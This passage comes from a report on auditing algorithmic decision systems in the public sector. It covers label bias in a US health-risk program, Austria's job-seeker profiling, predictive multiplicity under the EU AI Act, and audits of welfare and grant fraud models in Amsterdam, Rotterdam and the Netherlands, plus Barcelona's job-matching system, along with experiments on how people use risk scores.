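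The program predicted costs, and patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the extra care. At that cut-off, black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

A program can predict patients' medical bills very well and still rank their needs wrongly. At the hospital, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. They made fewer ordinary outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from minorities, so white patients' bills are higher.

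Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect by comparing white patients just above the cut-off with black patients just below it, and swapping them whenever the black patient was sicker, until no difference in health remained. The swaps raised black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

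An auditor should test a model against the stated purpose of the programme that uses it. This programme's purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs. Cost would be the right target if a hospital ran the programme only to save money.

A benefits agency could similarly train its fraud model to predict any irregularity, an overpayment above €500, or an irregularity that the applicant did not successfully contest. The developer should train one model for each target and compare the lists of people they flag. If the first list contains many cleaners with changing hours whose mistakes average €20, and the second does not, the agency would learn that the first model mainly finds small errors by people with complicated incomes. The third target would have been particularly useful in the Dutch childcare affair if parents had been able to contest decisions effectively.

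This test needs a second, better measure of what the authority cares about. The hospital had one in its medical records. Many agencies have only the finding an officer recorded, so they cannot discover by retraining the model that it predicts the wrong target.

### A disputed Austrian model

Outsiders can sometimes test a model without access to it. In 2018 the Austrian employment service began piloting a system that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work. The service would give less support to people with good chances (group A) and send people with poor chances (group C) to outside organisations, leaving most of its own courses for the middle group (group B). Critics objected that the published formula lowered the scores of women and of people from outside the EU. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020 for lack of a legal basis. The service won its appeal, and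 the authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court.

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the version for young adults from its published weights. They applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as job seekers in Vienna in 2014 and whose later employment they knew. This version has no Group C, so it only separated people with good chances of finding work from those who should get support.

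The model was right 67% of the time on the 30% of cases that the researchers kept for testing. Only about a third of these young people found work within the official period, so assigning everyone to the support group would have been about as accurate. Half of those classified as having good chances found work, compared with the 73% promised in the employment service's documentation.

The model's errors also differed by sex, but not in the way critics had predicted. The version for young adults gives women a small bonus but makes a large deduction if they have children, which it never does for men. Among people who did not find work, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be placed in the group with good chances, and so to lose priority for support. The published error rates imply that the model made this mistake with only about ten people in the whole test, so the result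 suggests the direction of the gap but is not enough to measure its size.

Achterhold and colleagues then tried several corrections. One, which applies different cut-offs to men and women, reduced the gap from 19 points to 4 but raised the share of all unsuccessful job seekers who would wrongly lose priority from 7% to 11%. The figures imply that this share fell for women and rose sharply for men, so the gap narrowed partly because more men who needed help would not get it. Achterhold and colleagues consider the loss of performance from such corrections tolerable, but the job seekers affected might disagree. Using a separate cut-off for each sex is also legally risky.

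The researchers' rebuilt model may also differ from the real one. The employment service said the published formula was a simplified version of its procedure, and the researchers had to use survey answers for health and childcare. Researchers would not have to guess at such details if an authority published its full model and test data.

### Equally accurate models, different people

All the tests so far compare groups. An individual's outcome can depend on choices that nobody thought about, such as the random number used to start the training. The fraud model in the benefits example makes 1,200 errors in 10,000 applications. Another model could make as many errors but on entirely different applicants, and the two would then disagree about 2,400 people. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

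Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a way to measure it. The developer first finds the most accurate model, then trains many more with different settings and on different random samples of the data, and keeps those whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Each person then gets a conflict ratio:

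conflict ratio = (number of models on the smaller side) ÷ (number of all models kept)

If 110 of 200 models flag an applicant and 90 do not, her ratio is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45. A ratio of 0 means all the models agree, and 0.5 means they are evenly split. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose ratio exceeds a level δ. With δ = 0.4, it counts only people on whom the models are nearly evenly split.

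In the experiments, varying the training data mattered more than the number of models. On artificial data in which half of the cases had purely random outcomes, 10,000 models trained on one fixed sample missed much of the disagreement between models, while 200 models trained on resampled data came close to the true amount. The experiments also used COMPAS records on American defendants, for which another program could list every sufficiently good model of a simple type, more than two million in all. For 52% of the defendants, at least one of those models disagreed with the others. A set of only 500 models showed disagreement for 48%. The method therefore needs little enough computation for an ordinary audit.

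These percentages depend heavily on the margin. In the main experiment, on American employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted others that were up to ten percentage points less accurate. Few agencies would consider a model with 1,000 more errors per 10,000 people equally good. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare outcomes, because a program that never flags anyone would count as equally good as the benefits agency's fraud model, yet disagree with it about every applicant it flags. Frohnapfel and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their data, and note that developers can use other measures. A benefits agency could keep only the models that find nearly as many irregular applications as the best model among the 1,200 they rank highest.

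The legal part of the proposal is more debatable. The AI Act requires the technical documentation to state the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that providers must assess performance for individuals, and that conflict ratios are one way to do it. But a provider could reasonably argue that the word "or" makes error rates by group sufficient. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not specify which individuals to assess, and that the forthcoming standards will determine the method.

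Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that a provider supply the alternative models along with the main one, because it cannot know whom a city will score. The city can then calculate the ratio for each new applicant. This is sensible whatever the law requires. They also want a person to examine the cases with high conflict. In the benefits example, officers already examine every flagged file, so the agency might instead stop treating a contested flag as grounds for suspicion.

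A result with a low ratio can still be wrong. Two hundred models trained to predict health costs would probably all rate a black patient with few bills as needing little care, and they would all be wrong because they use cost as a measure of need.

### What old records leave out

A benefits agency knows the outcome only for applications that its officers checked. Suppose they checked 1,200 of last year's 10,000. A new model would also have selected 1,200, but officers checked only 500 of these, and found 300 irregular. The outcomes of the other 700 are unknown. The new model's precision could be anywhere from 25% (300 ÷ 1,200), if none of the 700 were irregular, to 83% (1,000 ÷ 1,200), if all of them were.

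Counting every unopened application as correct gives the new model the lowest possible figure, and generally favours whichever model best imitates the officers' old habits. Reporting only the result for the opened files, 300 out of 500 or 60%, is not much better, because officers had some reason to open those files and not the others. An auditor should ask for the full range of possible figures and for the number of selected people without a known outcome.

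Some organisations do not record enough data for even this calculation. Galdón-Clavell found that Barcelona's employment agency kept no record of candidates the platform's search left out, and did not systematically record what happened to those it shortlisted.

When an agency offers help, the recorded outcomes include the effects of past help, as with the hotline calls in Allegheny County. Caseworkers may have sent some of the young people in Vienna on courses during the period for which the researchers counted who found work, so the test does not show who would have found work without support.

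Past applicants also did not know about the model, so the old records do not reflect how people change their answers once they know about it. In the Austrian formula for young adults, a health problem lowers the score considerably, and a lower score brings more support. Once job seekers learn this, some will report problems they would previously have kept to themselves, and others may exaggerate.

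Finally, a test on past records assumes that officers follow the model. If they dismiss half of the flags, or dismiss them more readily for some applicants than others, the real results will differ from the calculated ones. Only pilots and experiments with staff can show how officers respond to the flags.

### The price of better evidence

The most direct way to fill in missing outcomes is to check some applications at random. In the original benefits example, the model leaves 8,800 applications unflagged, of which 600 are irregular. If officers check 500 of these 8,800 at random, they will find about 34 irregular ones, and the agency can estimate that between about 400 and 800 unflagged applications are irregular. Narrowing that range to between 500 and 700 would take 2,000 checks. When the agency retrains the model, it should count each of the 500 randomly checked cases about 18 times,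 because each represents about 18 unflagged applications.

At three hours per check, 500 checks take one officer roughly a working year, and about 466 of the people checked will have done nothing wrong. The agency can reduce the burden by using data it already holds and by continuing to pay the benefit during the check. Officers should not know which files were randomly drawn, because they may examine those files less thoroughly.

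Random checks are least informative about small groups. Only about 90 of the 500 applications would come from group B, where one in eight unflagged applications is irregular, and the estimate for that group would range from about 6% to 19%. Drawing 250 people from each group would help, but applicants in B would then be more than four times as likely as those in A to face a check, only because of their group. If the groups differ in ethnic origin, that would itself be discrimination. It is better to draw at the same rate from everyone and combine the results from several years.

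Agencies cannot use the same method when they allocate support, because withholding it from people only to collect data would be unethical, as Achterhold and colleagues point out. The objection is weaker when there are too few places for everyone, so a lottery among people near the cut-off is the more defensible experiment.

The drawback of testing on later periods is the delay. Kern and colleagues could not use unemployment spells that began in 2017 because their records ended that December. The data would have included people who found work quickly but nobody whose spell had lasted more than a year. A model ready for launch in January 2018 would therefore have had its latest test on people who lost their jobs in 2016.

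Kern and colleagues repeated their test for each year from 2011 to 2015, training the models on earlier years each time, and found that the models did not fail in any year. This is reassuring about ordinary years, but none of the five included a shock like the pandemic. A developer with longer records could train a model on good years and test it on the worst recession in the records. If the model fails, the agency should decide before launch how large a rise in unemployment would make it switch the model off.

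## Audits of real systems: Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Dutch student grants and Barcelona

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a welfare fraud model, on past applications, corrected a bias it found, and then piloted the model on real applicants for a few months. Smart Check did well on the past applications but failed in the pilot. Few authorities have run both kinds of test and disclosed the results. Outsiders have also examined a fraud model in Rotterdam, a risk profile for Dutch student grants and the candidate search at Barcelona's employment agency, but only after those systems had been in use for years.

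### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of investigations, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

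The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, then adds up the points an applicant gets on each curve. An official can see how much each input, such as the applicant's assets, contributed to the score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnic origin. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

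An officer then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and an official from another department made the decision. The city described these steps, and training to keep staff from relying too much on the model, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by journalists at Lighthouse Reports who examined the model. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The model therefore learned from people officials already suspected, and from judgements that two officials might have disagreed on.

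### The fairness measure the city chose

The city decided to equalise the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought that precision measured efficiency more than harm. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
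|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags were correct slightly more often for non-Dutch applicants, so a vendor reporting only precision could have claimed that the model favoured them. But non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off on the city's own measure. Among people whose applications gave no reason for an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged.

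The last two figures differ because the false positive share is calculated over all applicants, including those whose applications did deserve a closer look. The rates imply that officials considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data worth investigating, and 47% of the Dutch ones. If the city had brought both false positive shares to 15%, the false positive rates would still have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants. The false positive share is useful to a city that cares about the total burden on each group, but it is a poor measure of the risk that someone whose application needs no investigation will be flagged, which is probably what most applicants would want to know.

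### Objections from welfare clients

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which all approved, but the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advise the city, did not. After its first meeting on the subject in autumn 2021, the Council persuaded the developers to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but it then withdrew. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

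Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters that the Council had distrusted the project from the start. She agreed that caseworkers discriminated too, but thought the city should first deal with the cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build a model to find people entitled to welfare who had never applied.

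Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefit system. He may be right, but the Council's point about proportionality did not depend on emotion. If 3 in 100 applications are fraudulent, the model will mostly find mistakes and missing documents, and a home visit is a heavy response to those.

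### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For the rest, the test treated the caseworkers' original judgement as correct, so it did not count errors that both the caseworker and the model had missed.

The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which authorities rarely do. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

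The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants are labelled worth investigating.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
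| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, origin no longer predicts the label, so inputs that only indicate origin do not help the model predict it. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

After the correction, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened, as expected given the conflict between fairness measures. Results also got worse for parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

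De Zwart had warned officials of a similar problem. He wrote that correcting for nationality might leave migrant women worse off than either women or migrants in general, and that this bias would be hard to detect. In the same month, after years of work, the city told the city council that it planned to start the pilot. It went ahead, and councillors never voted on it.

### The pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and it was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted investigation.

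The model probably flagged too many applications because about half the cases in its training data were positive. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 means about a 9% chance that an application deserves investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have fixed this part of the problem.

The bias is harder to explain. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test. The correction may have gone too far, or the people who applied that summer may have differed from those in the old records.

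Chance could also explain the gap, at least between men and women. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged, and chance can easily produce a difference of 18 people. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would be a much less likely explanation. A pilot of this size can reveal a large new bias but cannot rule out a moderate one, and the city should have worked out beforehand how many applications it needed.

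Accounts also differ on what the city could compare the results with. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, in which case the city would have had only its earlier figures for comparison.

### Why the city stopped, and the case for continuing

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning's more cautious reason was that the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

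Some of the team wanted to continue for another 12 months. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whose judgements its test had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

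Berkers and Chen are right about the inconsistency, but the city still had reason to stop the pilot, even if the differences between groups were pure chance, because Smart Check was supposed to reduce needless investigations and had increased them. The developers could have kept working without risk to anyone by having the model score applications in the background while caseworkers chose which to investigate, as in the first test. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

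Amsterdam last changed Smart Check's entry in its Algorithm Register in September 2025. The city marked the model as out of use but left in the claims that the model treats groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff. The entry does not include the pilot's results.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam used a model on people who already received welfare, and for much longer. From 2017 the city ranked about 30,000 recipients every year by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018.

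Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how reporters obtained Rotterdam's model after more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam handed over its code and, eventually, the working model. It refused to release the training data, but it sent a web file with charts of each variable, and the reporters found real records in the file's source code. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed these records by mistake.

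The 12,707 records had no names and did not show who had broken the rules. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe two tests they ran on each of the model's 315 inputs. The first compared the scores of real groups, such as mothers and fathers with everyone else. The second changed a single trait. To test sex, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They also had to keep more than 130 links between inputs consistent, so that, for example, a person with no children did not have a two-year-old.

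The two tests can produce quite different results. Parents were about twice as likely as other people to be in the top 10% of scores. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, only about 11% of people scored above the same cut-off. Most of the gap therefore came from traits associated with being a parent, such as a past relationship. Women's real scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only each person's sex produced a difference of almost 0.02, so other traits offset part of the effect of sex.

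About 20 inputs concerned people's Dutch language skills, and changing all of them from "good" to "poor" made people 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. Migrant mothers, a profile the reporters put together from several traits, were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men to be flagged.

According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the model's inputs came from caseworkers' subjective impressions. The model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. Being young raised the score more than any other trait, although the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the model's categories could have revealed its biases before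 launch. That seems clearly right, at least for the language inputs and the comments.

The model was also not very good at finding irregularities. By the city's own evaluation, it was 50% better than picking people at random. About 21% of cases in a random sample had some irregularity, so the model would have found irregularities in roughly 32% of the cases it picked. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the evaluation, called this "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but 11 more irregularities per 100 investigations is a small gain for so much intrusion, particularly when they include honest mistakes on a form.

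The reporters could not find out whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city refused their request for outcomes by group. Their results therefore show who came under suspicion, but not how often the suspicion was wrong.

The city accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and now considers the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The code contained a test for whether the model selected some groups too often. The city said it never ran that test, but had run similar ones and found that the model did select some groups too often. In 2021, a member of the city government had insisted that there was no bias in the model's input or output.

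Rotterdam later abandoned an improved version because it could not rule out discrimination, according to the city's *Re-examining benefit recipients* entry in the Algorithm Register. The city also states there that the old algorithm did not process age. But age was the most important input in the version that the reporters examined, which the city used in 2020 and 2021.

### Student grants: an audit with official statistics

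The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, needed no machine learning to produce a similar result. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a fixed formula to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents, which entitled them to a larger grant:

risk score = education factor × (factor for age and distance from parents + adjustment for address history)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational training, 1.1 for the next level, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. If the part in brackets came to 60, a student at the lowest vocational level scored 72 and was high risk, while a university student of the same age who lived just as far from home scored 48 and was not. The AI Act's definition of an AI system would probably not cover the formula, because people wrote its rules by hand.

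DUO had no data on its students' ethnic origin. After journalists and lawyers raised the alarm, it asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for totals by origin. The office holds population registers and can link them to a list of students without revealing anyone's background. It rounded each total to the nearest ten and withheld groups of fewer than ten people. In its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, the non-profit Algorithm Audit then used these totals to examine whether education, age and distance acted as proxies for a migration background.

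The formula labelled students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent, partly because they tend to live closer to their parents after moving out. Officials then added a larger disparity when they chose whom to visit, which an audit of the formula alone would have missed. They selected these students for home visits 6.2 times as often as the rest, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Even among students whom the formula rated low risk, officials picked those with a migration background 1.8 times as often as the others.

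Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that an earlier investigation by the consulting firm PwC had confirmed indirect discrimination, and that the minister found it worrying that nobody had evaluated the process for so long. Students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants, and students won one case in four. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance. The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the risk factors and ruled that DUO had breached the GDPR.

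DUO switched to random checks. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, a Dutch state commission on discrimination wants the whole government to do the same or check everyone. The commission also criticised DUO for not properly considering alternatives to the algorithm. Random checks catch fewer offenders per visit, but they treat all students alike.

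### Finding groups without data on origin

Private companies cannot ask the statistics office for such totals, and a public body may wait a long time for them. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried to find the disadvantaged students without data on origin, then checked the result against the official totals. Their method sorts people into clusters, or groups with similar characteristics.

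1. Choose what to compare. The researchers used the share of students whom the formula labelled high risk, because DUO knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students.
2. Set aside 20% of the students for a later test and put all the others in one cluster.
3. Find the cluster in which the label varies most. A cluster where half the students are high risk varies more than one where nearly everybody has the same label.
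4. Split that cluster in two by education, age band and distance band. The program starts with two typical profiles, assigns each student to the profile that matches on more characteristics, updates each profile to the most common values among its members, and repeats.
5. Keep the split if both parts are large enough, then return to step 3. The program stops when no cluster can be split any further.
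6. Assign the students from step 2 to the finished clusters, and test whether the share labelled high risk in each cluster differs from the share among everyone else.

The separate test in step 6 is essential because the program looks for differences and will find some even in random data. When Holstege and colleagues simulated data with no bias, the clusters differed substantially in the records used to create them, but not in fresh records. As with any comparison of many groups, the test also has to be stricter when there are more clusters.

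For 2014, after leaving out students whose distance from their parents was unknown, the method divided 214,599 students into three clusters. The last column is estimated from the official totals, which the clustering did not use.

| Typical students | Number | Labelled high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
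| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clustering therefore singled out the same students as the official statistics. The cluster with the most high-risk labels also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background. It was defined by vocational education and living close to home, the characteristics that the official totals had shown to be proxies. The 2019 data produced two clusters, with similar results. The formula labelled 46% of one cluster high risk and 17% of the other, and an estimated 36% and 14% of their students, respectively, had a non-European background.

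The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the clustering used the same three characteristics as the formula, and so largely reproduced its rules. Anyone who saw factors of 1.2 and 0.8 could have guessed that vocational students would be disadvantaged. Only the official statistics showed the link to origin, which made the difference a matter of discrimination law.

Three clusters are also a coarse summary. If origin made no difference within each cluster, students with a non-European background would be about 1.5 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk, based on the figures in the table. The ratio in the official statistics is about 2, although they compared these students only with those of Dutch descent. The method also could not detect the officials' bias in choosing home visits, because it covered only the formula's label.

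The clustering method should be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can guess from the rules which groups are disadvantaged. Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for experts, who would still have to ask who is in each cluster and whether the difference is justified. An auditor who finds a suspicious cluster has a good reason to request official statistics.

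### Barcelona's employment agency

In Barcelona, by contrast, Galdón-Clavell had a detailed record of what happened to candidates but almost no information about the software. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022, and followed them through seven stages.

| Stage | Who or what decides | Gap in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | No set procedure for reviewing its requirements |
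| 2. Analyst takes it on | Agency | No comparison between analysts |
| 3. Choice of search terms | Analyst | Terms not kept |
| 4. Search | TalentClue, a commercial platform | Matching and ranking rules secret |
| 5. List of results | TalentClue | No record of candidates left out |
| 6. Shortlist | Analyst | No reasons kept |
| 7. Hiring | Employer | No systematic information on outcomes |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, so an audit that compared only these shares would have found nothing wrong.

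The gap appeared when Galdón-Clavell separated vacancies by salary. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.829 for higher-paid jobs and 1.01 for lower-paid ones. It was 0.758 for full-time jobs, while for part-time jobs the agency shortlisted women at a slightly higher rate than men. In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies matched with women's profiles also paid less than those matched with men's.

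The audit uses the American four-fifths ratio as a warning sign rather than a strict cutoff. The ratio among better-paid jobs is 0.829, just above the 0.8 threshold, but the gap is still large and statistically significant.

The data cannot show what caused these gaps. They contain no information on qualifications, skills or work experience, and some of the men may have suited the jobs better. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts chose the matches. But analysts may have considered the hours a candidate wanted. The shortlisting rates in all three salary bands are well below men's overall rate of 11.89%, so the bands cannot cover every vacancy.

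Other results are even less certain. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared in the data. The agency might have excluded them, or someone might have removed them while preparing the dataset. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. Because the vendor also kept its matching rules secret, Galdón-Clavell could not say whether the software, the analysts or the pool of candidates was responsible. The agency therefore does not know which of the seven stages to fix.

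### What each auditor could see

| System | What the auditors had | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | The model, its code, and error counts for eight characteristics | Combinations of characteristics, and whether the counts were right |
| Rotterdam | The model, its code, and training records without outcomes | Whether suspicion was wrong more often for some groups |
| Student grants | The formula, students' risk scores, and official totals by origin | The origin of individual students, and the true outcome for about 99% of them |
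| Barcelona | Five years of records on candidates and vacancies | The platform's rules, the search terms, and candidates' qualifications |

None of these auditors had all four of a working model, individual records, true outcomes and protected characteristics. The Rotterdam reporters had the model but no outcomes, so they could show exactly how speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score but could not calculate false positive rates. The Barcelona audit had outcomes but no model, so it could calculate those rates but could not show how a particular trait changed a score. Auditors who can get only part of this evidence should prioritise outcomes if they want to measure harm, and the model if they want to find its cause.

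Amsterdam came closest to giving full access, under an arrangement that Lighthouse Reports believes was the first of its kind (*The Limits of Ethical AI*). Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Each total covered a single characteristic, such as sex or citizenship, so the reporters could not check de Zwart's warning about migrant women without a separate count for that group.

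The reporters also had to trust the city. They saw no sign of manipulation, but city staff could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some figures differed from the city's own bias report. An authority could reduce the need for trust by saving the exact data and code behind every published result and by letting the auditor watch the tests run. Either precaution would take very little work before launch, but saving the data and code becomes difficult once staff have moved on and the data have changed.

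All this evidence comes from organisations that opened their systems to outsiders, willingly or under pressure, so it may not be typical of other organisations. Rotterdam and Amsterdam attracted international criticism largely because they disclosed more than others. The French social security agency CNAF, which also scores benefit recipients for fraud, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

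## Experiments with the people who use model outputs

The AI Act's oversight and transparency rules are based on the assumptions that officials can notice and correct a model's errors, and that information about how the model works helps them do so. Researchers have tested both by randomly assigning people to make the same decisions with or without a model's output, then comparing their answers with known outcomes.

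### Early experiments with risk scores and readable models

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 members of the American public to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, and one group also saw a risk score for each. With a cut-off of 50%, the false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score and 14.8% for people with it. The score alone would have had a rate of 10.1%, so people who saw it produced more false positives, on average, by departing from it.

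Participants also used the risk score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided predictions, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% of the way for white ones. This raised predicted risk by 7.7 percentage points for black defendants and 6.4 for white ones, a difference of only 1.3 points. Participants also went above the score more often for black defendants (30% of predictions, compared with 22%), apparently because they reacted to earlier arrests and convictions that the score had already counted. Even so, seeing the score moved participants' false positive rate about 39% of the way towards the score's lower rate for both groups.

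A score can also change how people act on a risk they have estimated. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated estimating risk from deciding what to do about it in an experiment with 2,140 lay participants. People who saw a score predicted more accurately, but they became more cautious about granting government loans for home improvements even when they thought the risk was the same, which cut the aid by 8.3%. In decisions about detention before trial, they reacted more strongly to higher risk, which increased the racial disparity by 1.9%. A benefits officer who sees a fraud score might similarly give less weight to the harm a delayed payment does to a family, which would change the agency's policy without anyone having decided to change it.

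*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula.

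The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. When people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model's. Both remedies cost little, and an agency could try them with its own staff. Auditors and claimants still need to check models, so the finding does not justify keeping models secret.

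### Professionals given biased or wrong advice

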